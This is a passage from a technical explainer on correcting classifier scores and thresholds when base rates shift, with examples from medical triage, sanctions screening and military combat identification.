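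An attacker can exploit the correction. Suppose a check looks for harmful commands, its scores follow the two bell curves, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, the best threshold is about 2.3 and the check misses 23% of harmful commands. An attacker then submits enough harmless commands to lower the base rate to 0.1%, while the number of harmful commands stays the same. An operator who follows the cost rule raises the threshold to 3.0, and the check now misses 51% of harmful commands.

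The cost rule is still right for a case when the operator knows only its score. The mistake is to pool the attacker's harmless commands with everyone else's. If the operator estimates the base rate separately for each source, the attacker can weaken the check only for commands from the accounts used to send those harmless commands. This may not be enough if the attacker sends harmful commands from the same accounts, so the operator could also wait to relax the check until reviewers have confirmed the lower estimate on a random sample.

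An attacker may choose the moment of the change as well. CUSUM theory partly allows for this. Xie and colleagues describe a criterion based on the average delay for the worst possible moment and the worst possible run of earlier observations. A slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest such delay of any procedure with the same limit on false alarms. This guarantee assumes that the operator knows what the data will look like after the change, but an attacker can choose that too. For instance, an attacker can raise the share of harmful cases so slowly that each new estimate of the normal level absorbs the increase. Comparing current data with a fixed early period, as well as with recent weeks, makes a slow increase harder to hide.

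Saerens and colleagues mention the minimax rule as a way to avoid estimation altogether, though it remains a costly choice when positives are rare.

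## Correcting scores and thresholds after a shift

Once an operator has an estimate of the new base rate, the correction itself is short. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of every case by the same factor, so it adds the same constant to the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds). Let *b* be the base rate for which the scores are calibrated and *b′* the new one. A score *p* then becomes *p′*, where

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + c, \qquad c = \ln\frac{b'}{1-b'} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

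Suppose a bank calibrates its fraud filter at a base rate of 10%, the rate then falls to 1%, and the filter gives a payment a 95% probability of fraud.

1. The log-odds of 95% are ln 19 = 2.94.
2. The constant is ln(1/99) − ln(1/9) = −4.60 + 2.20 = −2.40.
3. The corrected log-odds are 2.94 − 2.40 = 0.54, which means odds of 1.7 to 1, or a probability of 63%.

If the bank blocks payments above 91%, it should now let this one through. Only payments with an uncorrected score above 99.1% still qualify.

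Any error in the estimated base rate causes an error in the constant added to each case's log-odds. If an operator estimates 0.31% when the true base rate is 0.1%, the constant is about 1.1 too high, and every case's odds come out at about three times their correct value.

The log-odds correction is also only one of many ways to match a new base rate. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, discusses banks that know roughly what share of their borrowers will default but not which ones. The simplest method multiplies every probability by the same number. If the default rate doubles from 2% to 4%, a borrower at 60% then gets an impossible 120%, whereas the log-odds correction gives 75%. Other methods avoid impossible values but still give different results because each assumes a different kind of shift, which for the log-odds correction is a pure prevalence shift.

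Tasche's analysis implies a check that needs no labels. If only the base rate has changed, the corrected scores of current cases should average to the new base rate. If their average differs from the estimated base rate, either the estimate is wrong or something else has changed. The check is useful only when the estimate comes from an outside source, such as public health records, because the EM method chooses the base rate that matches the average corrected score.

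### Why temperature scaling is not enough

Temperature scaling is probably the most popular way to recalibrate a neural network. It divides the log-odds by a single number *t*, which developers fit on labelled data. The next table compares it with the correction for a fall in the base rate from 10% to 1%.

| Original score | After the base-rate correction | After temperature scaling with *t* = 2 |
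|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 33% |
| 50% | 8% | 50% |
| 95% | 63% | 81% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 93% |

A fall in the base rate should lower every score, but temperature scaling moves scores towards or away from 50%, so it raises some, lowers others and leaves a score of 50% unchanged.

Temperature scaling can still be useful before the correction, because adding the constant gives correct probabilities only if the original scores are calibrated. Suppose the fraud filter is overconfident, and only 80% of the payments it scored at 95% were fraudulent at the old base rate. At the new base rate, 27% of such payments are fraudulent, but adding the constant to the original score gives 63%. Dividing the log-odds by 2.1 first would turn the 95% into 80%, and adding the constant would then give the correct 27%.

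The operator also needs to know which base rate the scores already reflect, because it may differ from the one in last year's records. If the developers trained the filter on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent payments and never recalibrated it, the constant for a base rate of 1% is −4.6 instead of −2.4. The operator can estimate the built-in rate from labelled data. *Prevalence adjustment*, part of the documentation for the calibration package calzone, demonstrates this on a simulated dataset from which half the positives were removed, leaving 33% positives. The software searched for the base rate that best explained the scores and found 49.9%, close to the original share. The correction then reduced the average calibration error from 8.0 to 0.9 percentage points.

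Iqbal and colleagues found that EM can make calibration worse when it starts from the wrong class shares. On a dataset of financial news, the commercial model Jev had an average calibration error of 10.7 points under simulated shifts. EM reduced this to 8.9 points when it started from Jev's own average prediction, but raised it to 17.2 points when it started from the true class shares. Jev's scores were biased against the most common class, so the class shares built into them differed from the true ones.

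### Thirty medical image tasks

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested the correction on 30 public datasets, including X-rays, MRI scans and endoscopy images. They trained a neural network for each task and tuned decision thresholds on a test set with equal numbers of each class. They then simulated hospitals with different class mixes by drawing subsets of held-out images in which the most common class was one to ten times as frequent as the rarest.

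Their method combines temperature scaling with an added constant for each class. They fit both on the original calibration data, but weight each class by its expected share in the new hospital divided by its share in those data. The hospital supplies an estimate of its base rates but no labelled images.

Calibration error grew with the imbalance for unadjusted scores and for scores adjusted only by temperature scaling. With the weighted method it stayed close to zero, even with random errors added to the estimated base rates. On the 24 tasks with two classes, thresholds tuned on the balanced test set did not transfer to the new mixes. Choosing the most probable class from the corrected scores instead gave an expected cost 25% lower on average than choosing it from the uncorrected scores.

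The two types of error had equal costs in this experiment, so the 25% is a reduction in the number of mistakes. The gain could be larger or smaller where a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss. An imbalance of 10 to 1 (a base rate of 9%) is also mild compared with real screening. Godau and colleagues created the shifts by resampling, which did not change how positives and negatives look, and this is the best case for the method.

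Hospitals would still gain from a correction that takes so little effort, but few developers seem to use one. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that mentioned recalibration. A 2025 extension, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment*, adds a step for estimating the base rates from the new data, and it reports that the estimates were accurate and reliable.

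### How far a few labels go

In practice, what the cases look like often changes along with the base rate. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, studied this with models that detect emotions in text. They used three datasets, taken from Reddit comments, film subtitles and social media posts, which people had labelled for five emotions, including fear. Two fear classifiers trained on different datasets flagged 71% and 8% of the same 2,765 texts, although they ranked the texts in nearly the same order.

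Öhman and Koufakou trained a model on each dataset and applied it to the other two, which gave 30 combinations of emotion and direction. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). The next table shows how much worse the transferred models did than models trained on the new dataset.

| Correction | What it uses from the new dataset | Excess Brier score |
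|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.112 |
| EM | Unlabelled texts | 0.122 |
| Constant calculated from the two base rates | The base rate | 0.055 |
| Constant fitted to labels | Labelled texts | 0.031 |
| Platt scaling (a fitted constant and a fitted multiplier) | Labelled texts | 0.029 |
| Isotonic regression (any curve that keeps the order) | Labelled texts | 0.023 |

Using the known base rate removed about half the excess error, and fitting the constant to labels removed 72%. More flexible methods added little. EM made the error slightly worse, and calibrating the models on their original data beforehand did not help. EM treats every change in the scores as a change in the base rate, so it probably counted differences in language and labelling as differences in how common each emotion was.

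The same models show how badly an old threshold can fail. The model trained on film subtitles had an average F1 score of 0.02 on social media posts with its original thresholds. (F1 combines sensitivity and predictive value, and 1 is perfect.) Choosing new thresholds on labelled posts raised the score to 0.56, compared with 0.70 for a model trained on the posts.

Öhman and Koufakou repeated the recalibration with 25, 50 and 100 labelled texts. For the subtitles, about 50 worked nearly as well as the full set. The Reddit dataset needed more, because small random samples often contained no examples of the emotion. When Öhman and Koufakou made sure that both classes were present, 25 were almost enough. Operators have the same difficulty when positives are rare. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing no positives. Reviewers can find positives faster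 by looking at high-scoring cases, but the operator must then weight the sample to correct for that selection.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order of cases, so using more labels to estimate that constant cannot fix a bad ranking. For surprise, the transferred models were 82% less able to separate positives from negatives than a model trained on the new dataset, and an operator in that position needs a different model.

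Iqbal and colleagues estimated how many labels that takes. They compared Jev, which needs no training examples, with classifiers trained on 100 to 5,000 labels and on full training sets. DeBERTa, a standard classifier, needed 100 to 250 labels to overtake Jev on hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on sorting home assistant requests into 64 types. When there were 150 types, DeBERTa was not clearly ahead even after training on all 14,939 labels.

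A newly trained model may also need recalibrating. After training on 2,500 labels to sort requests into 150 types, DeBERTa was right 82% of the time, but its average confidence was 32%. An operator who required 90% confidence would reject many correct answers.

The same study compared ways to recalibrate seven systems under simulated shifts. On the two datasets with the worst calibration, temperature scaling with added constants, followed by EM, gave the lowest error in 13 of 14 comparisons. For Jev on hate speech, where EM alone barely helped, this method cut the error from 27.1 to 7.1 points. The constants came from labelled data collected before the shift, so an operator can prepare them in advance.

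Average results can make an unchanged threshold look safer than it is. Iqbal and colleagues set each system's threshold to accept the most confident 80% of cases. Averaged over many moderate shifts, the error rate among accepted cases rose by at most 2.3 points for any system, but one shift raised it by 35 points. An operator faces one particular shift, so the worst cases matter more than the average.

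### A correction that released the wrong patients

A correction can match the new base rate and still lead to worse decisions. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this for models that predict whether a lung cancer patient will die within two years.

The system uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's probability into a set of plausible outcomes. For each patient in a calibration sample, the method calculates a score for how poorly the prediction fitted the true outcome, equal to one minus the probability the model gave that outcome. If the permitted error rate α is 0.10, the cut-off is roughly the 90th percentile of these scores. A new patient's set includes every outcome with a score at or below the cut-off. If new patients are like the calibration patients, the set contains the true outcome at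 least 90% of the time, a share called coverage.

The system releases a patient without review if the set contains only survival, and flags the patient as urgent if it contains only death. If the set contains both outcomes or neither, a person reviews the case.

Li and colleagues applied models trained on one group of patients to a second group with a lower death rate, in which 28 of 123 patients (23%) died within two years. They randomly split the second group 200 times, each time using 31 patients to fit the constant, 31 to set the cut-off and 61 to test the decisions. The next table gives average results for a model based on clinical data. The last row follows from the two above it.

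| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sent for human review | 100% | 42.5% |
| Patients who died, released without review | 0% | 39% |
| Overall coverage | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| Coverage among patients who died | 1.000 | 0.610 |
| Coverage among survivors | about 0.89 | over 0.99 |

A hospital that checked only workload and overall coverage would have approved the correction. Overall coverage hardly changed because the errors moved from one group to the other. Before the correction, all the errors involved survivors and did no harm because a person reviewed every case, but afterwards nearly all involved patients who died.

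The correction lowered every score, which made survival look more plausible for everyone. Survivors made up three-quarters of the calibration patients, so they largely determined the cut-off. Many patients, including some who died, then had scores low enough to exclude death from their sets.

The 90% guarantee permits this result. Let π be the base rate of deaths and $C$ the coverage among patients who die. Overall coverage is highest when every survivor's set is right, so

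$$1 - \alpha \le \pi C + (1-\pi) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad C \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

With α = 0.10 and π = 0.228, the guarantee ensures only 56% coverage among patients who die. At a base rate of 10% or less, it ensures no coverage among these patients, so a system could release every patient who will die and still achieve 90% coverage overall.

### Why nine events are the minimum

The obvious remedy is to set separate cut-offs for deaths and survivors, which guarantees 90% coverage in each group. Adding a constant to every score then doesn't change decisions, because it preserves the order within each group. With this rule, the clinical model released only 1.7% of the patients who died but sent 95.6% of all patients for review.

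The calibration samples had too few deaths to allow many releases. With *n* deaths in the sample, the method's cut-off is the value in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the best fit to the worst. For eight deaths and α = 0.10, this is 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There are only eight values, so the method includes death in every patient's set and releases nobody. With nine deaths, the position is exactly 9, so the cut-off is the value for the worst-fitting death.

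A new patient who dies is equally likely to hold any rank among all the deaths when they are ordered by fit. With eight earlier deaths, the new one has a 1 in 9 chance of fitting worse than all of them, which exceeds the permitted 10%. With nine, the chance is exactly 1 in 10.

Samples of 31 patients averaged seven deaths, and 77% of them had eight or fewer. Li and colleagues calculate that at this death rate, a hospital needs 55 calibration patients for a 90% chance of at least nine deaths. At a death rate of 1%, it would need about 1,300.

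Nine events are a bare minimum. The 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, and with nine events, about 13% of samples give a cut-off that covers fewer than 80% of future events. When Li and colleagues used 61 patients for calibration, nearly every sample had enough deaths, but the system still sent 85% of patients for review. Using more patients for calibration also left fewer for testing whether the releases were safe. The outcome is survival at two years, so a hospital that waits for these labels is correcting for the patients it saw two years ago.

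These results come from one small group of patients, and the share of deaths released varied widely between splits. A second model, based on features of the scans, released 41% of the patients who died both with and without the correction, so the correction is not always the cause. Li and colleagues did not measure whether a review would have helped anyone. Their results are still a good reason to count released positives directly before reducing human review.

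### Who may change a threshold in service

A hospital may know its own base rate better than a medical device's manufacturer does, but in the United States the manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for AI software should contain, and the agency reissued the guidance in August 2025.

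In a plan, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, describes how it will develop each one and test it against pass marks fixed beforehand, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without asking again. If it departs from the plan, for instance because an update misses its pass mark, it will probably need a new submission before making the change. Selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal.

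The plan can allow different changes at different sites if it states which local conditions justify them, so a manufacturer could give each hospital its own constant. The FDA will also consider automatic updates, though it notes that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on their range.

Speed is the best argument for automatic updates. In the earlier example of a system that handles 1,000 cases a day, a fall in the base rate led to about 300 mistaken actions in a month, so waiting a month for a committee can allow many mistakes. The correction is also unusually easy to check and limit in advance, since it is one number and doesn't change the ranking of cases.

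The argument against automatic correction is that software may correct for the wrong change, as EM probably did in the emotion study. In the lung cancer audit, a program that checked only workload and overall coverage would have accepted the harmful correction. A person could make either mistake too, but is more likely to notice that the patients or the scanner have changed.

Automatic updates are easier to justify when they only make the system more cautious. If an update makes a triage program send more patients for review, staff lose time but can reverse the change the next day. If an update makes it release more patients, some may come to harm before anyone sees a label, so that change should wait for a person's approval and enough labelled events. When both errors are irreversible, neither kind of update is safe by default.

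A limit on the constant could enforce this. For example, a plan might let software lower the log-odds by up to 1, which covers a fall in the base rate from 10% to 4% but not to 1%. The limit should apply to the total change since a person last reviewed the system, because small updates could otherwise add up to a large one.

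## Sanctions screening: rare matches, changing lists and costly misses

The definition of a positive in sanctions screening can change from one month to the next, whereas the definition of a disease usually stays the same. When a government adds a person to its sanctions list, that person becomes a positive at once, even after years as an ordinary customer, and the bank must freeze their money.

### How a bank compares names

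Screening software compares the names of every customer and the parties to payments with the names on the list. It standardizes the names, for example by converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation. It then calculates a match score, usually from 0 to 100, and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, treat thresholds from 80 to 95 as realistic.

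Most systems use fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling. A common method counts the edits (letters inserted, deleted or replaced) that turn one name into the other:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{edits}}{\text{length of the longer name}}\right)$$

Suppose a sanctions list contains a man called Aleksandr Belkin. The English spelling of his name, Alexander Belkin, is three edits away and scores 81. Aleksandra Belkina, a woman's name, is two edits away and scores 89. At a threshold of 85, the software flags the woman but misses the man. Lowering the threshold to 80 catches him but also flags many more innocent people.

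Other methods handle reordered words and missing middle names, but names from other alphabets remain difficult. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) invented customers based on people on the UK and EU lists and screened them at a threshold of 85. The software found every customer whose name matched the list exactly. When names were given in Turkish spelling, it found 90.5% of customers with Cyrillic names but only 69% of those with Arabic names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A system's sensitivity therefore depends on whom governments have listed.

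### What a bank can undo

After an alert, an analyst compares the customer's date of birth and other details with the list entry. If the customer is clearly not the person listed, the analyst clears the alert and releases any payment. Doubtful cases go to an investigator. If the match is real, the bank normally freezes the money (also called blocking) and reports it. If the sanctions prohibit the transaction but don't require a freeze, the bank rejects the payment.

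| Decision | What remains if it was a mistake |
|---|---|
| Hold a payment for review | The bank can release it, but a deadline may have passed |
| Freeze an innocent customer's account | The bank can unfreeze it, but the customer may have missed rent or wages |
| Close an innocent customer's account | The bank can offer a new one, but the customer may have lost business or been unable to pay bills |
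| Release a listed person's payment | The bank usually cannot get the money back |
| Return a payment that it should have frozen | The listed person has the money again |

Returning a payment can be as final as releasing one, even though it can look cautious. In *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, describes a bank that returned a payment to its sender shortly after the sender came under UK sanctions. The bank had not screened the returned payment against the updated list.

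### When the list grows overnight

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, governments extended their sanctions lists faster than most banks had planned for. The *Annual Review April 2021 to August 2022* (2022) from OFSI, the Treasury office that enforces UK financial sanctions, counts 1,271 additions under the UK's Russia sanctions between 22 February and 24 August 2022. The whole UK list had 3,121 entries at the end of March 2022, and OFSI counted 4,331 two years later. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports 2,275 additions to the main U.S. list in 2022, up from 743 in 2021. Russia accounted for 1,698 of the 2022 additions. By early 2024, the U.S. Treasury put the two-year total of Russia-related designations at over 4,000.

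The amount of money frozen grew far more than the number of names. UK firms had reported £44.5 million under the Russia sanctions in September 2021. Between February and October 2022, they reported £18.39 billion, about 400 times as much.

A longer list also raises the false positive rate, because more innocent customers resemble someone on it. If each new name resembles as many customers as an old one, a list that grows by 40% produces about 40% more false alerts. Suppose two banks each have a million customers, of whom two are listed, and each bank gets 14,000 alerts. The list then grows by 40%, adding eight customers of the first bank and none of the second.

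| | Alerts | True matches | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both banks before the change | 14,000 | 2 | 1 in 7,000 |
| First bank after the change | 19,600 | 10 | 1 in 1,960 |
| Second bank after the change | 19,600 | 2 | 1 in 9,800 |

Both banks see the same rise in alerts, but an alert has become much stronger evidence at the first bank and weaker evidence at the second. Neither can tell from the alert rate alone whether its base rate has changed. In practice, the number of extra alerts also depends on how closely customers' names resemble those added to the list, so a bank with many Russian-speaking customers would get more false alerts from the 2022 additions than a bank with few.

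Banks also have little time to react. OFAC, which runs the main US list, added two customers of MidFirst Bank to it at 12:36 p.m. on 21 September 2020 (OFAC, 2022). By 5:48 p.m. the bank had processed five transactions worth $604,000 for them. MidFirst believed its supplier rescreened all customers daily, but the supplier did so only once a month, and the accounts stayed open for 14 days.

Even a daily check that night would have come too late for 98% of the value that moved. However, $400,000 of it moved between one customer's own accounts at MidFirst, where the bank could still have frozen it. Speed therefore matters at least as much as the threshold when a customer has just been listed. The FCA found that only about two-thirds of the firms it assessed updated their lists within a day.

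### Strict liability as a cost ratio

A 2022 law introduced strict civil liability for breaches of UK financial sanctions, so OFSI can fine a bank that neither knew nor had reason to suspect that it was dealing with a listed person.

In February 2023, a person on the UK sanctions list opened an account at Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland, using a British passport that spelled their name differently from the list. The screening software raised no sanctions alert, and the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) sets out the resulting fine of £160,000, which would have been £320,000 if the bank had not reported itself.

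Suppose reviewing an alert costs £10 and missing a listed person costs £160,000. By the cost rule, the bank should review any match that has more than about a 1 in 16,000 chance of being a listed person. At that threshold, it would accept about 16,000 false alerts to catch one more listed person, so it is rational for nearly all its alerts to be false.

Few breaches end in a fine, though. OFSI issued only two in the year to March 2022. If one miss in 50 led to a £160,000 fine and the others cost nothing, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 320, which still allows a great many false alerts. Firms also still benefit from taking care under strict liability. OFSI counted outdated training and poor use of available name data against Bank of Scotland when judging the seriousness of its case.

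### How many alerts are false

The best official evidence comes from the FCA, which counted firms instead of alerts. It found that among firms that repeatedly screened their customers, 95% had not identified any true customer match since 2022, and 98% had not identified one in payments. If those findings were right, every customer alert at 95% of these firms in that period was false.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that Starling Bank, a British online bank, got about 48,000 alerts, or 14 per 1,000 customers, when it rescreened its 3.5 million customers in February 2023. Even if 100 of those alerts had been true, the other 99.8% would have been false. A later check of 3,988,143 past payments produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments.

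A firm that finds no true matches may have no customers on a sanctions list, or its system may be missing them. Starling's software compared individual customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people and organisations on the UK list, because a faulty setting limited it to people with UK citizenship or residence. At least one person on the list had opened an account.

### Sampling above and below the line

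Banks can check a threshold by looking at the cases closest to it, which compliance staff call above-the-line and below-the-line testing. With a threshold of 85, it could work as follows:

1. Reviewers examine a sample of alerts that scored between 85 and 90. If none is a true match, the bank considers a higher threshold.
2. The bank runs the software at 80 and reviewers examine a sample of pairs that scored between 80 and 85. If any is a true match, the bank considers a lower threshold.

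The method is much better at showing that a threshold is too high than that it is low enough. One true match among 300 pairs below the line is strong evidence for lowering it, because 1 in 300 is far more than 1 in 16,000. But by the rule of three, 300 pairs without a true match only show that the rate is probably below 1%. Reviewers would need about 48,000 pairs without a true match to show that the rate is probably below 1 in 16,000.

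True matches are rare, so testers can instead measure sensitivity by feeding the software altered versions of listed names. This covers only the kinds of alteration the testers thought of. The test also needs repeating when the list changes, since results based mostly on Arabic names are weak evidence of how well the software detects newly listed Russians.

### What supervisors require

New York's Part 504 requires the financial institutions it covers to test their sanctions filters before and after introducing them. They must keep checking whether the sanctions list and the threshold settings still suit their risks, and must document how the filter works. The rule doesn't prescribe a threshold or a maximum miss rate.

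The FCA tests firms' screening systems with its own set of listed names and variants. Its *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023), which covers more than 90 firms, reports that some systems were so sensitive that they overwhelmed reviewers with false alerts, while others missed listed people after minor changes to their names. Many firms had large backlogs of alerts after the Russia listings.

In the 2026 results, 90% of alerts in tests with exact names identified the right party, compared with 75% in tests with slightly altered names. These are shares of alerts, so they do not measure the share of listed names the systems missed. Some failures had little to do with spelling. A title such as "Doctor" could lower a score below the threshold, and some systems skipped one-word names or could not process very long ones.

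The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 in September 2024, partly for its sanctions controls and partly for opening 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers despite agreeing not to. Starling's screening software raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months, even though the bank had millions of customers and the UK was adding names to its sanctions list. Figures on alert volumes would have shown the problem, but Starling kept none. It also had no record of ever testing or calibrating its screening.

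### The Federal Reserve staff study

Better matching could reduce false alerts without raising the threshold. Allen and Hatfield, of the US Federal Reserve Board, compared language models with fuzzy matching on 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists. They paired each name or address with an identical copy, a variant, a similar but different one, and an unrelated one. OpenAI's GPT-4o helped write the close variants, and models from four other companies rated the 2,756 pairs.

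On average, across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true matches. Smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives and also found 11% more true matches. Some of the language models' advantage came from easy cases such as "Ltd" for "Limited". They found 40% more matches than the average fuzzy method on the raw text, but only about 17% more after the researchers standardised common abbreviations.

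Half the pairs in the test were true matches, a far higher share than a bank would see. The language models found 11% more true matches with 92% fewer false positives, which multiplies the likelihood ratio of an alert by about 14 (1.11/0.08). If one alert in 10,000 was true before, about one in 720 would be true with the language models. Staff would have far fewer alerts to review, but more than 99.8% of them would still be false.

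The gain could be smaller for people's names, which Allen and Hatfield left out. An innocent customer may have exactly the same name as a listed person, and then no comparison of names can tell them apart.

The language models gave most pairs a score near 0 or 100, so moving the threshold hardly changed their results. Allen and Hatfield point out that a bank could therefore set a very high threshold without losing many matches. But scores clustered at the extremes also make it harder for a bank to adjust how cautious it is when the base rate changes.

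The larger language models took about three minutes to rate 400 pairs, while fuzzy matching took seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore tested a cascade that accepts pairs with a fuzzy score above 98, dismisses those below 45 and sends only the rest to a language model. It took 45% less time with almost the same accuracy. A bank would have to test the cut-off of 45 on its own names, because a true match that scores below it never reaches the language model.

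### Letting a model clear alerts

Few outsiders can check such results on real cases because sanctions data are usually proprietary or restricted, according to *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a public benchmark for matching sanctions records. Huyut's experiment used public lists and invented customers, and included dates of birth. Three open models, which a bank can run on its own computers, decided whether to clear each alert or send it to an investigator. Huyut compared them with a simple rule that cleared an alert only if the dates of birth conflicted.

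| | Listed people wrongly cleared | Innocent customers sent to an investigator, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Date-of-birth rule | 0% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma | 1.6% | 0.6 |

The miss rates leave out 21 invented customers whose dates of birth Huyut's software had generated wrongly. With them included, the rule appeared to miss 1.8% of listed people. All three models also passed a safety test that Huyut had set in advance, but they failed it once those customers were removed.

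Whether a 1.6% miss rate is acceptable depends on the base rate. A bank with a million customers and 14,000 alerts, each costing £10 to review, would save about £140,000 if Gemma cleared nearly all the false alerts. If each miss costs £160,000, the bank should expect to lose £2,560 per listed customer at that miss rate, compared with using reviewers who never make mistakes. It would save money overall if it had fewer than about 55 listed customers, and most banks probably have none. New listings could take a bank with many Russian clients above that number in a day, without any change in the model's error rates.

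But £160,000 is a fine, and the harm to the public may be much larger. If one missed party does £10 million of harm, the saving does not cover the risk from even one listed customer. Huyut recommends using a rule to compare dates and having people check a sample of the alerts that a model clears, because the missed people are among those alerts.

### Innocent customers and missed parties

A wrongful freeze costs the bank little, so a threshold based only on the bank's costs gives too little weight to innocent customers. Suppose a wrongful freeze does £5,000 of harm to the customer and a miss does £160,000. If the bank had to decide immediately whether to freeze an account, the cost rule would favour freezing at any probability above about 3%. Among customers right at that threshold, the bank would freeze about 32 innocent people for every listed one. A £10 check of the date of birth can spare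 most of them, so the bank has good reason to hold a payment briefly on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before a long freeze or an account closure.

Holds meant to be brief can last for days, however. Over a quarter of firms told the FCA that they took three to five days on average to resolve alerts about names, and about a fifth took as long for alerts about payments. The delays fall repeatedly on people whose names resemble a listed one. A bank can prevent repeat delays by recording that a reviewer has cleared the match, as long as it reviews the match again when the list entry changes. From July 2027, EU rules will also let customers ask for an explanation of certain automated decisions, such as a refusal to keep them as customers, and challenge those decisions.

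A sanctioned party that screening misses can do lasting damage within hours, so a low threshold is easier to defend for review than for freezing. Review only helps if the reviewer gets the answer right, which is harder after hundreds of false alerts. At Bank of Scotland, a reviewer discovered that a customer had been under sanctions but wrongly concluded that the UK had lifted them. Another £75,000 reached the account before the bank restricted it four days later.

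More information can reduce both misses and false alerts, which a change of threshold cannot do. Bank of Scotland also screened for politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions and those close to them), using a commercial list that included the spelling of the name in the customer's passport. This check produced an alert the day after the account opened. If the bank had added the same spelling to its sanctions list, it could have caught the customer without lowering the threshold for anyone else.

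## Combat identification: few enemies among many friendly aircraft

An air-defence crew may have one minute to decide whether a mark on a radar screen is an incoming missile or a returning friendly aircraft, whereas a bank can hold a payment for a day while an analyst checks a date of birth. Firing on a friendly aircraft (a false positive) and letting a missile through (a miss) can both be irreversible.

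### How crews identify a track

Radar produces separate detections. Software or an operator links them into a track, which represents one object, and then someone has to decide what the object is. NATO's airspace control doctrine, *AJP-3.3.5*, sorts tracks into friendly, neutral, hostile and unknown. Crews can judge a track by its behaviour, for example whether it keeps to the height, speed and route in the flight plans. They can also use a characteristic signature, such as the object's radio emissions, or send the object a query.

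The query is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A ground station, ship or aircraft sends a coded signal, and a transponder on the other aircraft replies automatically. In Iraq in 2003, coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4, which Mode 5 has since replaced.

A correct encrypted reply is very strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or switched off. NATO planners draw lines on the map where crews turn IFF off on the way to a target and on again when returning.

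Suppose that 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply to an identification query and that hostile aircraft never reply. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of the aircraft being hostile, but the probability that a silent aircraft is hostile also depends on what proportion of the aircraft in the area are friendly.

| Friendly tracks per hostile track | Chance that a silent track is hostile |
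|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.4% |
| 200 | 33% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 1 | 99% |

If the equipment that sends the query is faulty, no aircraft replies, so silence is not evidence of whether an aircraft is hostile. With 20 friendly tracks per hostile one, a crew unaware of the fault would put the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile at 83%, when it is really about 5%.

Mode 5 adds a "lethal interrogation", a last query before firing. The NATO doctrine allows it only as a safeguard against friendly fire, not as a way to identify a track. Operators can therefore hold fire because of a reply, but should not treat the lack of a reply as grounds to shoot.

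### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed its performance in the invasion of Iraq. Patriot's task there was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

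Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members.

Over the 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). The Board puts the ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to 1. From the same figures one can calculate two very different error rates:

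- Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties, a false positive rate of about 0.005%.
- Two of the eleven targets it engaged were friendly, or 18%, so its positive predictive value was 82%.

The rate of friendly aircraft hit per sortie tells a pilot how dangerous friendly batteries are, but a crew about to fire needs to know the share of targets that are friendly. Bayes' rule connects the two. If we count all nine missiles as detected, an engagement has a likelihood ratio of 20,500. The prior odds of a missile were 9 to 41,000, so the posterior odds are 4.5 to 1, or nine missiles for every two aircraft. For 99% of targets to be hostile with so few missiles in the air, Patriot would have had to hit no more than one friendly aircraft per 450,000 sorties.

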